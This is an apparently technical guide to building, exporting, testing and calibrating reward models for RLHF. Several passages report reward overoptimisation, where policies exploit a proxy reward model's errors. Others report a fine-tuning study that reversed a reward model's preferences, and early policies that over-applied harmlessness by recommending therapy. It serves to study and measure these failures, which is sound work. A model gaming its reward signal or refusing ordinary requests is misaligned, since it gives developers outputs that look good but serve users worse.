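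Suppose five reference responses score 1, 3, 4, 5 and 7. Their mean is 4 and their standard deviation is 2. For a target mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1, the multiplier g is 1/2 and the offset b is 0 − 0.5 × 4 = −2. The five scores become −1.5, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.5, and a new response with a raw score of 8 gets 2. Huang and colleagues followed the 2020 project and shifted the scores without rescaling them, by building a constant into the scalar head. Here the constant would be −4, giving −3, −1, 0, 1 and 3.

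The shift matters when the reward includes a fixed number. Ziegler and colleagues gave a score of −1 to any response that didn't end properly, which is a penalty when ordinary scores average 0. The scores of Nvidia's HelpSteer2 model extended much further below zero than above it. On that scale −1 would be close to the top, so the policy would learn never to end its responses properly.

The gain has a larger effect. A raw score gap of 2 corresponds to a predicted 88% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring response. Scaling by 0.5 reduces the gap to 1 and the prediction to 73%, so anyone who wants probabilities has to divide by the gain first. Temperature scaling, a later calibration step, fits such a divisor from data. The gain also changes the weight of the reward relative to the KL penalty, so a developer who halves the scores and wants the same policy must halve β too. Standard GRPO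 needs neither correction, because it rescales each group's scores anyway.

Developers can also centre the scores while fitting the model. The 2025 version of Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling* describes an extra loss term equal to the square of the sum of a pair's two scores, which Eisenstein and colleagues proposed in 2023. The term is 64 for scores of 5 and 3 but 0 for scores of 1 and −1, although both pairs differ by 2. Hugging Face recommends a weight of 0.01 and leaves the term off by default. Because the term acts on each pair, it can also reduce differences in average score between prompts, which a single bias applied to every score can't do.

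The training system may rescale the rewards again. Huang and colleagues tested reward whitening, which divides the rewards in each small batch by their standard deviation. Training with whitening produced shorter summaries, which a judge model, GPT-3.5, preferred less often, though the difference mostly disappeared between summaries of similar length. This kind of setting is part of the training run, not the reward model, so a developer should record it separately from g and b.

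### What the export has to contain

In TRL, a developer passes a finished reward model to the policy trainer by giving the path to its folder, as Mintlify's copy of the documentation shows. Anything that affects the score has to be in that folder or set correctly in the training system. RewardTrainer's upload function sends the model and its tokenizer together. NeMo RL's example configuration has separate entries for the model, tokenizer, numerical precision and reward model type, so any one of them can be wrong on its own.

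A chat template first joins a conversation's messages into one string and adds markers to show where each turn begins and ends. Lambert notes that the markers differ between model families and that small mismatches with the tokenizer can break training. Some templates also add text, such as the Qwen2 template in Hugging Face's *Chat Templates*, which inserts an instruction to be a helpful assistant whenever the conversation has no opening instruction. A reward model fitted with that template was trained with this sentence in front of nearly every prompt. A training system that only joins prompt and response will omit the sentence without crashing.

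Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* describes how the RewardBench team found a wrong template while investigating a user's complaint about a cost model. On 985 comparisons, the model's accuracy was 45.2% with the right template and 46.6% with the wrong one, but its average score for chosen responses was 3.61 with the right template and 2.68 with the wrong one. Part of that difference may come from padding and truncation settings, which the team also changed. Still, anyone checking only accuracy would have missed the change in average score. A higher score from a cost model marks a more harmful response, so a developer who used it as a reward without reversing the sign would repeat the 2019 error.

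The tokenizer then splits the string into numbered fragments called tokens. If the training system loads another model's tokenizer, the same numbers stand for different fragments and the scores are meaningless. A subtler fault arises when the policy and the reward model use different tokenizers, because the response has to be converted to plain text between them. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* points out that turning tokens into text and back can give different tokens.

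A reward model needs a rule for handling long inputs. When a Reddit post ran past 512 tokens, Huang and colleagues removed its last paragraph. In one case this shortened the input from 519 tokens to 449 and kept the closing cue that asks for a summary, which a cut at token 512 would have removed. By default, RewardTrainer discards any comparison in which either text exceeds 1,024 tokens, so the reward model is not trained on longer texts, although the policy may well write them.

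The network computes a number at every position, but only one of those numbers is the score. Huang and colleagues read it at the end token, a special marker that closes the response. In one of their examples the value there is 0.65. One token earlier it is 0.24, and one before that −1.83. Several ordinary choices can move the reading:

- Their code finds the end by looking for the first padding token (filler that makes texts in a batch equally long) and stepping back one place. If the end token also serves as padding, as it does in TRL when the tokenizer has no padding token, this method would stop one token early.
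- Lambert's teaching code counts the real tokens and subtracts one, which works when the padding comes after the text. Policies need it before the text in order to generate. With ten real tokens and five padding tokens in front, that code would read the fifth real token instead of the tenth.
- The RewardBench team found a tokenizer that cut off the end token when it shortened a text.

Hugging Face's 2023 post and the 2024 paper differ on where OpenAI's 2020 code reads the reward model's score. The post places it just before the end token, and the paper places it at the end token.

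The scalar head can be lost when developers train an adapter, a small set of added parameters, and leave the original network unchanged, as many do. Hugging Face warns them to list the head among the parts to train and save. Otherwise, the adapter learns to work with a random head, and the program that reloads the model may create a different random one. Heads can also have the wrong shape. RewardBench reports that many public reward models had more than one output.

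Numerical precision also differs between programs. RewardTrainer loads models in 32-bit format by default, but since version 5 the library it is built on has defaulted to the format in the model's settings. NeMo RL's example uses bfloat16, a 16-bit format. Between 4 and 8, bfloat16 values are 1/32 apart, so scores of 5.00 and 5.01 become equal.

The program that runs the reward model may convert its output. vLLM's *Reward Usages* says that vLLM, a widely used program for running language models quickly, treats reward models as classifiers. For models that it converts automatically, it applies softmax by default, which exponentiates the outputs and divides each by their total. If the model has only one output, every response therefore scores 1. The sigmoid would preserve the order of the scores but shrink the gaps between high ones, turning 5 and 8 into 0.993 and 0.9997. The training library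 verl turns the conversion off when it requests scores. Defaults also depend on the task and the version. Older vLLM documentation lists a "reward" setting that returned the network's internal numbers instead of a score. One user, xs1997zju (2024), loaded an NVIDIA reward model in the mode for text embeddings and received 8,192 numbers, where the published example gave a score of −3.28125.

### A parity test

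A parity test compares the scores from the fitting code with those from the training system. Two projects have documented partial versions. Hugging Face, for its 2023 reproduction, ran the same padded input through OpenAI's original code and its own, and the printed outputs for the real tokens agreed to within about 0.0001. verl's *Multi-turn Rollout Support* says the library tokenises each finished conversation in two ways and logs a warning if the results differ. The fuller procedure below is a recommendation based on the faults above.

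1. Choose a few hundred stored responses of varied length and topic. Include some pairs in which nobody would dispute the better response.
2. Score them in the fitting code. Save the tokens, the position of the reading, the raw score and the score after shift and scale.
3. Score the same texts in the training system, through the function that the policy update will call.
4. Compare the tokens and positions, which should match exactly.
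5. Compare the scores. Look at the largest difference, because an average lets errors in opposite directions cancel.
6. Compare the rankings, and confirm that the better response wins in the undisputed pairs.

The pattern of any differences helps locate the fault. Suppose the fitting code gives four responses final scores of 2.1, 1.4, 0.9 and 0.4.

| Training system returns | Likely fault |
|---|---|
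| 4.1, 3.4, 2.9, 2.4 | A bias of −2 is missing |
| 4.2, 2.8, 1.8, 0.8 | A gain of 0.5 is missing |
| −2.1, −1.4, −0.9, −0.4 | The sign is reversed |
| 0.89, 0.80, 0.71, 0.60 | The serving program applies a sigmoid |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | The serving program applies softmax |
| 2.1, −1.8, 0.9, 0.4 | One response has lost its end token |
| New values at each loading | The head was not saved |

Comparing rankings alone would miss the missing bias, the missing gain and the sigmoid, since all three keep the order.

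Scores for the same text can't be expected to match exactly, because padding and batching can change them. Huang and colleagues measured an average difference of about 0.0005 between left and right padding, and called it negligible. The RewardBench team found a much larger difference when they gave one model five identical copies of a text. The scores ranged from −1.98 to −2.74 because the library did not properly support batches for that type of model, and it gave no warning. Even a strong, correctly built model's accuracy rose from 76.4% to 77.6% when they changed the batch size from 1 to 20. They concluded that an error of 1 to 3% is unavoidable in most accuracy results.

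A sensible tolerance is therefore small compared with the usual score gap between responses to the same prompt. GRPO requires more care because, when a group's true scores are nearly equal, dividing by their spread can magnify rounding errors until they look like real differences in quality.

The same test should also cover padded and truncated responses. A short response should score the same alone as in a batch with a longer one, where the program has to pad it. A response cut off at the length limit has no end token, and Huang and colleagues regard its score as undefined because the network was trained to give a score only at that token. They substitute −1, as Ziegler and colleagues did, so the test should confirm that the substitution happens and that −1 is a low score on the exported scale.

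An empty response still gets a score, because the network also takes the prompt as input. If that score is higher than the scores of mediocre attempts, the policy can learn to return nothing. The developer also has to choose whether to shorten inputs that exceed the maximum length used in fitting, reject them or give them a fixed score, and then check that the training system applies that choice.

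A parity check shows only that the exported model gives the same scores as the original. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a leading reward model on 1,000 harmful preference pairs from one domain reversed its preferences in seven others. A faithful export of the fine-tuned model would pass this check despite the reversal. Testing the model on the undisputed pairs would reveal the reversal, provided the pairs came from many domains and the developer knew the right answers independently of the model.

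### The release record

RewardTrainer can draft a model card, a short description that accompanies a published model, from the model's name, the dataset's name and a few tags. That is documented practice, but it is too little for someone who has to reproduce a score or decide whether to trust it. A fuller record would hold:

- a hash of the parameter files, which is a short fingerprint that changes if any parameter does
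- the version of the comparison data, the filters applied, and which prompts went into fitting, validation and final testing
- the rule that selected the checkpoint
- the template, tokenizer, length limit, reading position and precision
- the gain, the bias and the reference responses behind them, with a note of whether higher means better
- the versions of the software libraries
- a few example texts with their exact tokens and scores
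- the prompts and the policy for which the developer intends the model
- known failures

Library versions are easy to overlook. The same call to a chat template may return a different type of object in version 5 of Hugging Face's Transformers library than in version 4, and verl's source code includes a function to handle this change.

Comparing the reward model's hash before and after policy training also confirms that the model stayed frozen. Huang and colleagues started PPO's value network as a copy of the reward model, which is a common choice. The value network keeps learning throughout the run, while the copy used for scoring must not change, and a program could update the wrong one by mistake.

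Known failures should be described specifically enough to act on. For example, the smallest model that Huang and colleagues fitted had an overall accuracy of 62.8%, but it was right on only 50.8% of one batch of validation comparisons, which is no better than chance. A useful entry would include that batch result. The entry for intended use should name the policy as well as the kinds of prompt, since a reward model may suit one family of policies better than another.

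## Checking accuracy and calibration on new comparisons, from 2020

An exported reward model can reproduce its scores exactly and still rank responses differently than people do. The basic test measures pairwise accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the model gives the higher score to the response people preferred. It uses comparisons that were not used to fit the model or choose its checkpoint. A model that scores at random gets 50%. The test also needs a rule for ties, because 16-bit rounding can make two close scores equal. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for reward models that also put confidence bounds on their scores, counts a tie as an error.

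### The ceiling that disagreement sets

No reward model can match every choice, because people disagree about which response is better. In OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project, Stiennon and colleagues found that raters agreed with each other on 72% of the training comparisons they shared. Raters agreed with the researchers between about 65% of the time, for the weakest raters on the hardest comparisons, and about 85%, for the best raters on the easiest. The researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time on summaries from one small model, and reached about 95% only on comparisons they had discussed.

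The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, reports that the raters who supplied its data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Its reward models predicted those raters' choices with 72.4% accuracy and the choices of raters left out of the fitting with 69.6% accuracy, so they were about as good at predicting a rater's choice as another rater was. The team also hired raters without its screening test and used none of their labels for training. These raters agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, so the highest accuracy a reward model can reach depends partly on who is judging.

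The highest accuracy a model can reach may be higher than the agreement rate. Suppose that in every pair 84% of people prefer the same response. Two people picked at random then agree 0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 73% of the time, while a model that always picks the majority's choice is right 84% of the time. Suppose instead that people are unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly split on the rest. Agreement is again 73%, but no model can do better than 73%. Real data fall somewhere between these two cases, so if the agreement rate is 73%, the highest possible accuracy is between 73% and 84%.

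The summarisation data fit this account. When raters compared summaries from a small supervised model, one rater agreed with another 68.6% of the time, but agreed with the combined verdict of several others 74.4% of the time. Combining votes removes some of the noise in individual judgements, and a reward model fitted to thousands of labels can do the same.

Measured accuracy also depends on whose label counts as correct. On those same summaries, the larger reward model agreed with single raters 70.8% of the time and with the researchers 78.0% of the time. Two accuracy figures are comparable only if their labels come from similar people and the same number of votes. Raters' standards can also drift over a long project, so Stiennon and colleagues included comparisons between a baseline model's summary and a human-written one in most batches and checked that the share of wins stayed steady.

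### How many comparisons a test needs

If a model is right on 70% of 1,000 independent pairs, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000) ≈ 0.028,

or 2.8 percentage points either way. With 100 pairs it is 9 points, and getting it down to 1 point takes about 8,000 pairs. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the training data raised accuracy by about 1.1 points and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8, so a test on 1,000 pairs could easily miss either improvement.

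Testing two models on the same pairs makes it easier to tell which is more accurate. Suppose model A is right and model B wrong on 70 of 1,000 pairs, and the reverse is true on 40. A leads by 3 percentage points. The pairs on which both are right or both are wrong add almost nothing to the uncertainty, so the margin of error on the lead is about 2 points. With separate sets of 1,000 pairs for A and B, the margin would have been about 4 points, and the lead could have been due to chance.

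These calculations assume that pairs are independent, but the 36 comparisons from one InstructGPT ranking are not. If the correlation between outcomes within a ranking is 0.1, then 1,000 such pairs carry about as much information as 220 independent ones, and the margin grows from 2.8 points to 6. A developer can allow for this by resampling whole prompts. A program draws prompts at random with replacement until it has as many as before, then recomputes the accuracy. It repeats this a thousand times and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of results.

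In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues compared the reward model for an early Anthropic assistant with raters and researchers on about 320 test pairs. The model was several percentage points less accurate on these pairs than on the full test set, and the team suspected that the sample was unrepresentative. With 320 pairs, chance alone can change the measured accuracy by 5 percentage points.

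### Accuracy by topic, source and difficulty

Overall accuracy can hide a serious failure on one type of comparison. Bai and colleagues collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, and found that reward models trained mainly on one did much worse than chance on the other. Suppose 90% of a test set concerns helpfulness, where a model is right 75% of the time, and 10% concerns harmlessness, where it is right 40% of the time. Overall accuracy is 71.5%, which looks normal, yet training with this reward model would push the policy towards harmful responses.

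Agreement also depends on which model wrote the responses. Stiennon and colleagues measured agreement separately for summaries from four models. Both summaries in a pair came from the same model, so the reward model could not do well just by recognising the better summarisation model. The table gives their results for the larger reward model, with standard errors.

| Source of both summaries | Two raters agree | Reward model agrees with a rater | Longer summary wins |
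|---|---|---|---|
| Small supervised model, Reddit | 68.6% ± 1.7 | 70.8% ± 1.8 | 54.4% |
| Large supervised model, Reddit | 70.8% ± 2.6 | 69.7% ± 1.1 | 56.9% |
| Large policy after reinforcement learning, Reddit | 60.4% ± 5.9 | 62.3% ± 2.1 | 55.8% |
| Large supervised model, news | 66.9% ± 4.3 | 66.5% ± 1.3 | 62.4% |

The third row matters most for policy training because it is closest to what the reward model will have to score. Accuracy there was 7 to 8 points lower than on the supervised models' summaries. Raters also agreed less with one another, but the error on that figure is too large to tell how much of the drop in accuracy came from harder comparisons and how much from the reward model.

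On news articles, a type of text the reward model was never fitted to, its accuracy nearly matched the raters', at 66.5% against 66.9%. But always choosing the longer summary, the baseline in the last column, would have scored 62.4%, so much of the model's accuracy may have required very little judgement.

Bai and colleagues found a similar decline across three sources of responses. Their final reward model was right on 74% of test pairs from the starting model, 70% of pairs from best-of-n selection and 67% of pairs from policies already trained with RLHF. When they tested only pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold, accuracy fell as they raised the threshold. They give several reasons: good responses are harder to tell apart, the training data contained fewer of them, and two high-scoring responses tend to have similar scores.

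Accuracy on close pairs should therefore be reported separately. During policy training, the reward model mostly compares responses that the same policy wrote to the same prompt, and these are often nearly equal in quality. Accuracy on a test set full of easy pairs, such as a strong model's response against a weak model's, would overstate how useful the reward model's scores will be. Bai and colleagues left out comparisons in which the rater expressed only the weakest level of preference, so even their 67% excludes the pairs that raters found closest.

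### From accuracy to calibration

Pairwise accuracy uses only the order of two scores, but under the Bradley–Terry model the size of the gap between them also predicts what share of people prefer the higher-scoring response. A reward model is calibrated if these predicted shares match people's choices.

To check calibration, a program converts the score gap in each test pair into a predicted probability that people prefer the higher-scoring response. It sorts the pairs into bins by that probability and calculates how often people agreed with the model in each bin. One label per pair is enough, because the frequency comes from the whole bin. A reliability diagram plots the observed frequency against the predicted probability, and a calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of pairs in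 each bin.

In this invented example with 1,000 pairs, the model is overconfident:

| Average prediction | Pairs | People agreed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 500 | 58% | 2 points |
| 80% | 300 | 70% | 10 points |
| 95% | 200 | 80% | 15 points |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.07. Overall, the model is right 66% of the time, but its average prediction is 73%. If the model were calibrated, the two would be equal.

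Datasets usually list the chosen response first in each comparison. If a calibration check uses the predicted chance that the first response wins, the observed win rate will then be 100%, whatever the prediction. *RewardUQ* avoids this by counting each pair in both orders, with the label reversed in the second. Binning by the higher-scoring response, as above, also solves the problem.

A low expected calibration error (ECE) can be misleading. A model that gives every response the same score predicts 50% for every pair. If each pair is counted in both orders, the first response is preferred exactly 50% of the time, so the model's ECE is zero even though it can't tell better responses from worse ones. Errors can also cancel within a bin, for instance if the model is overconfident about code and underconfident about poems. Small bins, however, can raise ECE by chance. With 1,000 pairs in ten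 equal bins, even a perfectly calibrated model would typically have an ECE of about 0.03.

Roitman (2026), writing for practitioners in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, therefore prefers measures such as the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 or 0. It needs no bins, and it penalises both poor calibration and predictions that fail to separate winners from losers. The loss used to fit the reward model has the same advantages, so a developer can report it on the test comparisons alongside accuracy and ECE.

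### Correcting the scale with one number

Suppose pairs with a score gap of 2 show only 73% agreement instead of the predicted 88%. Halving the scores corrects this, since a gap of 1 predicts 73%. Temperature scaling is this correction with the divisor, T, fitted to data. A program takes a set of held-out comparisons and finds the T that minimises

−average of ln σ(gap / T),

where the gap is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. A T above 1 shrinks the gaps and corrects overconfidence, and a T below 1 widens them. The order of the scores stays the same, so accuracy does not change. Platt scaling, a related method, also adds a constant, but a constant has no use for pairs because swapping the two responses has to turn a prediction of 70% into one of 30%.

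After fitting T, the developer should measure calibration on comparisons not used to fit it. Roitman suggests that 50 to 200 labelled examples are enough to refit a temperature when the data change. For preference pairs, 50 looks too few. If every pair had a reward gap of 2 and the true T were 2, the 95% range for the fitted T would be roughly 1.2 to 5 with 50 pairs and about 1.8 to 2.3 with 1,000.

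Dividing by a single temperature, T, can't correct every kind of error. In the table above, a T of 2 changes the three predictions to about 55%, 67% and 81%. The ECE falls from 0.07 to about 0.03, but the model becomes slightly underconfident on the pairs that are easier to confuse and slightly overconfident on the rest. Roitman also notes that the same reward score can mean different things for a coding question and a piece of creative writing, which a single temperature for all prompts can't account for.

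### Published calibration tests

Bai and colleagues tested calibration by plotting accuracy against the score gap and comparing it with the Bradley–Terry prediction. They held out 35% of the data for this test, or about 49,000 comparisons, instead of their usual 5%, to get better statistics. Reward models fitted only to helpfulness data were very well calibrated. Those fitted to both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident, so people agreed with them a little more often than the scores implied. The models got this close without temperature scaling, which suggests that the Bradley–Terry loss can produce usable probabilities on familiar data. However, calibration was worse at high scores, which are the scores policy training produces.

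Four years later, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, examined every reward model on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard that was trained with the Bradley–Terry loss. Most prompts in this public benchmark come with one correct response and three incorrect ones. When the Bradley–Terry model is extended to several options, each response's probability of being the best of the four is its share of their combined strength. (The formula in the paper's appendix uses the reward scores as strengths without exponentiating them. This is presumably shorthand, because Bradley–Terry scores can be negative.) The team pooled the predictions for all four positions, sorted them into ten equal-width bins and computed the ECE.

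Well-calibrated models also tended to be accurate, but not always, so neither measure can replace the other. The link was strongest for safety and for spotting off-topic responses, and weakest for mathematics and for instructions with exact constraints. Thies and colleagues suggest that quality varies by degrees in the first two areas, while in the other two a small error makes the whole response wrong, so a model's confidence is a weaker guide to correctness.

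Unlike Bai's test, Thies and colleagues' test takes its ground truth from RewardBench 2, which labels one response as correct. A prediction of 70% is therefore calibrated if the response is correct 70% of the time, which doesn't measure whether 70% of people would prefer it. The published set-up also doesn't rescale the scores, so dividing them by a constant might remove part of the error in some models. Thies and colleagues leave the effect of poor calibration on policy training to future work.

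### What a change of scale does to training

Temperature scaling makes no difference to best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores.

Under a KL penalty, the scale of the scores does matter, because halving them has the same effect as doubling β. An overconfident reward model therefore moves the policy further from its starting point than the human preferences justify, unless the developer raises β to compensate. The size of this effect depends on the penalty. Bai and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.001, and their KL divergence typically stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty reduced the reward by less than 0.1 points. They thought it might have been unnecessary.

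The scale has a more direct effect when a developer adds several scores together. Suppose one reward model scores helpfulness and another scores safety. Response A leads B by 2 points on helpfulness and trails by 1.5 on safety, so A's total is 0.5 higher. If the helpfulness model is overconfident and its scores must be divided by a temperature of 2, A's lead on helpfulness shrinks to 1. B's total is then 0.5 higher, so even best-of-n selects a different response. Calibration puts the two scores in the same unit, but the developer still has to decide how much weight to give safety relative to helpfulness.

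A well-calibrated score is not necessarily the right reward for training a policy. Bai and colleagues used the score directly as the reward because earlier projects had done so, but wrote that there was "no good reason" for this choice. They thought penalising bad behaviour more heavily might improve a policy's worst responses.

The overall level of the scores is arbitrary, so a single score also can't be read as the probability that a response is good. Even if a developer has shifted the scores so that reference responses average 0, a score of 2 means only a predicted 88% chance that people prefer the response to one that scores exactly 0 on the same prompt, and both could still be bad.

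### Responses outside the test

Accuracy and calibration measure how well the reward model performs on the responses in the test set. Bai and colleagues hoped that, if the model was calibrated, they could use the reward during training to predict human preference. A one-point rise should mean that people prefer the new policy to the old one about 73% of the time. They limited this to raters like their own and to scores within the range they had tested. Raters who compared versions of the policy from different points in training found that it had improved a great deal, but their preferences did not match the predictions. The researchers attributed a significant part of the mismatch to the change in the kinds of response the policy wrote.

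A reward model with high test accuracy can still badly misjudge some responses. Anthropic's reward model was right on 86% of a separate set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, where people averaged 75%. But on a question in that set about how US presidential elections work, it strongly preferred a fluent explanation with the wrong number of electors to the better response, an admission of not knowing. Anthropic's researchers had written the false explanation by hand, whereas the reward model's training data contained only text from language models. Policy training makes the highest-scoring responses more likely, so it can lead to confident, false responses of this kind even if the test comparisons contained none.

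## Measuring overoptimisation before training, from 2022

Accuracy and calibration describe how well a reward model performs on responses already collected. They don't measure how far a developer can raise the score before higher scores stop meaning better responses. Measuring that requires deliberately raising the score and getting a separate judgement of the resulting responses.

### Two early warnings

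In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained several summarisation policies on an early version of their reward model, using KL penalties of different strengths. People then compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With heavier optimisation, people liked them less, although the reward model predicted the opposite, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. One policy, 250 nats from the reference policy, produced long, poor summaries full of recurring oddities, though they still conveyed the gist of the post.

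Human judgements of many policies are slow and expensive to collect, so Bai and colleagues tried a cheaper test in 2022. They split their comparisons in half and fitted a separate reward model to each half. They then trained a policy on one reward model and scored its responses with both. The two scores agreed closely until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used for training gave higher scores than the other, which suggests that the policy had begun to exploit errors specific to that model's half of the data. They repeated the test with reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and found that larger ones were more robust.

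The split-data test needs no new labels, but it can't detect a mistake that both reward models make. The two halves come from the same raters judging the same kinds of response. If those raters favour long answers, both reward models will learn to favour them, and their scores will still agree as the policy's answers get longer.

Bai and colleagues also found that a policy can be overoptimised for one quality and undertrained for another. Some of their early policies gave exaggerated responses to any remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed the slightest displeasure. The policy's harmlessness scores had reached the upper end of the range in the comparison data, while its helpfulness scores were still in the middle. Developers testing for overoptimisation should therefore report results separately for each kind of prompt.

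### An experiment with a synthetic judge

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, set out to measure the whole rise and fall of quality. This would have taken a huge number of human labels, so they replaced the human judge with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT.

The researchers sampled pairs of responses from a policy, and the gold model labelled the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. This gave 100,000 synthetic comparisons, of which they held out 10% for validation. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the other 90,000, then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using best-of-n and PPO. At every stage they could check the gold score, which the optimisation never used.

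They plotted the gold score against distance from the reference policy. For best-of-n, this distance comes from a formula that Stiennon and colleagues had used:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The KL divergence between best-of-n and the reference policy is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which can be derived from ranks. A response's rank, u, is the share of the reference policy's responses that score lower. For a random response, u is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The best of n responses ranks below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so its probability density at u is n × uⁿ⁻¹. That density is also the ratio of the response's probability under best-of-n to its probability under the reference policy. KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio for the best of n, or ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln u). The average of ln u is −1/n, which gives the formula.

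Best-of-8 is therefore 1.2 nats from the reference policy, and best-of-512 is 5.2 nats from it. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) treats the formula as an upper bound on the true divergence, which can be lower when responses repeat. If the reference policy writes the top-scoring response half the time, the divergence cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, for any n.

Gao and colleagues measured distance as the square root of the KL divergence, d = √KL. Bai and colleagues had found that the reward rises roughly linearly with d for much of training. Their explanation was that, for small changes to a policy, the reward grows in proportion to the change and the KL divergence grows in proportion to its square, so the reward grows in proportion to d.

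The gold score's gain, R, followed a different curve for each method:

best-of-n: R = d(a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b × ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. A larger b makes quality peak sooner and fall faster. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and its predictions held well when tested up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

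For example, if the best-of-n curve had a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gain would be R = d(1 − 0.25d), which is highest at d = 2. That is a divergence of 4 nats, or an n of about 147.

| n | KL (nats) | d | Gain in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 0.99 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 2.87 | 0.81 |
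| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Most of the gain comes from the first 16 samples. Quality stays within 5% of its maximum from an n of about 30 to about 1,100.

### What changed the curve

Larger proxy reward models gave higher gold scores and a smaller b, so they could withstand more optimisation. More data also helped, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on 2,000 comparisons left the validation loss at 0.684, close to the 0.693 of a model that scores every response alike. Training once on 8,000 comparisons lowered it to 0.655, so the improvement came from new comparisons rather than more passes over old ones. The team warned that the 2,000-comparison threshold might be specific to its set-up, because other internal results at OpenAI contradicted it.

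There was weak evidence that two proxies with the same validation loss are equally robust to optimisation, regardless of their size and how much data they were trained on. If this is right, the loss on held-out comparisons is an early guide to robustness that takes little compute to measure. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same divergence.

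The most surprising result was that adding a KL penalty, which most runs lacked, raised the policy's proxy score at any given divergence but did not improve its gold score. The penalty only made the policy settle closer to its starting point, so it worked like stopping the run early. The researchers cautioned that this finding could depend heavily on training settings, and PPO already limits the size of each update. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a KL penalty corrects for a faulty proxy score.

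The averages behind these curves hide a lot of variation. For one prompt, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-n with a 12-million-parameter proxy selected these answers:

| n | Answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rambling text about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
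| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The usual answer is a sponge. The proxy preferred a tornado, and the gold score correctly fell. But the gold model also scored the pothole above the sponge. It is itself an imperfect reward model, which Gao and colleagues list as the main limitation of their work. The experiment measures the gap between the proxy and gold models, but not the gap between the gold model and what people want. The proxy and gold models also shared an architecture and may have shared some errors. If so, overoptimisation measured against real people's preferences could begin sooner than these curves suggest.

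### A sweep before training

A developer can run a small version of this experiment on an exported reward model before any policy update. The steps below combine methods from Gao and colleagues and from Stiennon and colleagues, who tested values of n up to 2,048.

1. Choose several hundred prompts like those in the planned training run, leaving out any that were used to fit the reward model.
2. For each prompt, sample about 1,000 responses from the reference policy.
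3. Score them all with the exported reward model.
4. For n = 1, 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,000, take the highest-scoring response among n of the samples.
5. Ask people, or an independent judge, to compare each selected response with a fixed baseline, such as another random response from the reference policy. The judge should not know n or the score.
6. Plot the share of wins against d, next to the share that the score gaps predict, and find where the observed share stops rising.

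The predicted share is useful even if quality never drops during the sweep. If the score gaps imply that the selected response will be preferred 90% of the time but people prefer it only 70% of the time, the reward model is already overstating the improvement.

An AI judge makes it practical to judge every response in the pool. A program can then average over every possible set of n responses, which gives a steadier estimate than drawing one set. With four responses and n = 2, there are six possible pairs. The top-scoring response has the higher score in three of them, the second in two and the third in one, so the program weights their quality by 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Gao and colleagues used an estimator of this kind, taken from OpenAI's WebGPT project.

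If people judge the responses, the developer can save labels by asking them to judge only the selected ones. The same response often wins at several values of n. In the riddle example, the tornado answer won at n = 100, 300 and 1,000, so one judgement would have covered all three.

A flat peak is hard to find with a small sample. With 500 prompts, the margin of error on a win rate is about 4 percentage points, too wide to distinguish n = 64 from n = 1,000 in the invented example. The developer should report a range of n and use its lower end, which takes less compute and leaves more room for error.

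The judge's errors have to be independent of the reward model's. A second reward model fitted to the same comparisons, or the AI judge that produced the labels, will share many of its errors. Human judgements of even a few hundred selected responses check both the judge and the reward model. From 2023, researchers also tested fitting several reward models and looking at where they disagree. This method needs no outside judge, but the models also share many errors.

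### Why a pass is not enough for reinforcement learning

Poor results in the sweep are a good reason to reject a reward model, because selection among a few hundred ordinary responses is about the mildest optimisation there is. Good results say less about reinforcement learning, which usually moves much further from the reference policy. These are the divergences that Stiennon and colleagues recorded for three of their PPO policies, all with 1.3 billion parameters and trained on the same reward model:

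| KL penalty coefficient | KL at the end of training | n for the same KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3.8 nats | about 120 |
| 0.07 | 9.4 nats | about 33,000 |
| 0.05 | 19.0 nats | about 485 million |

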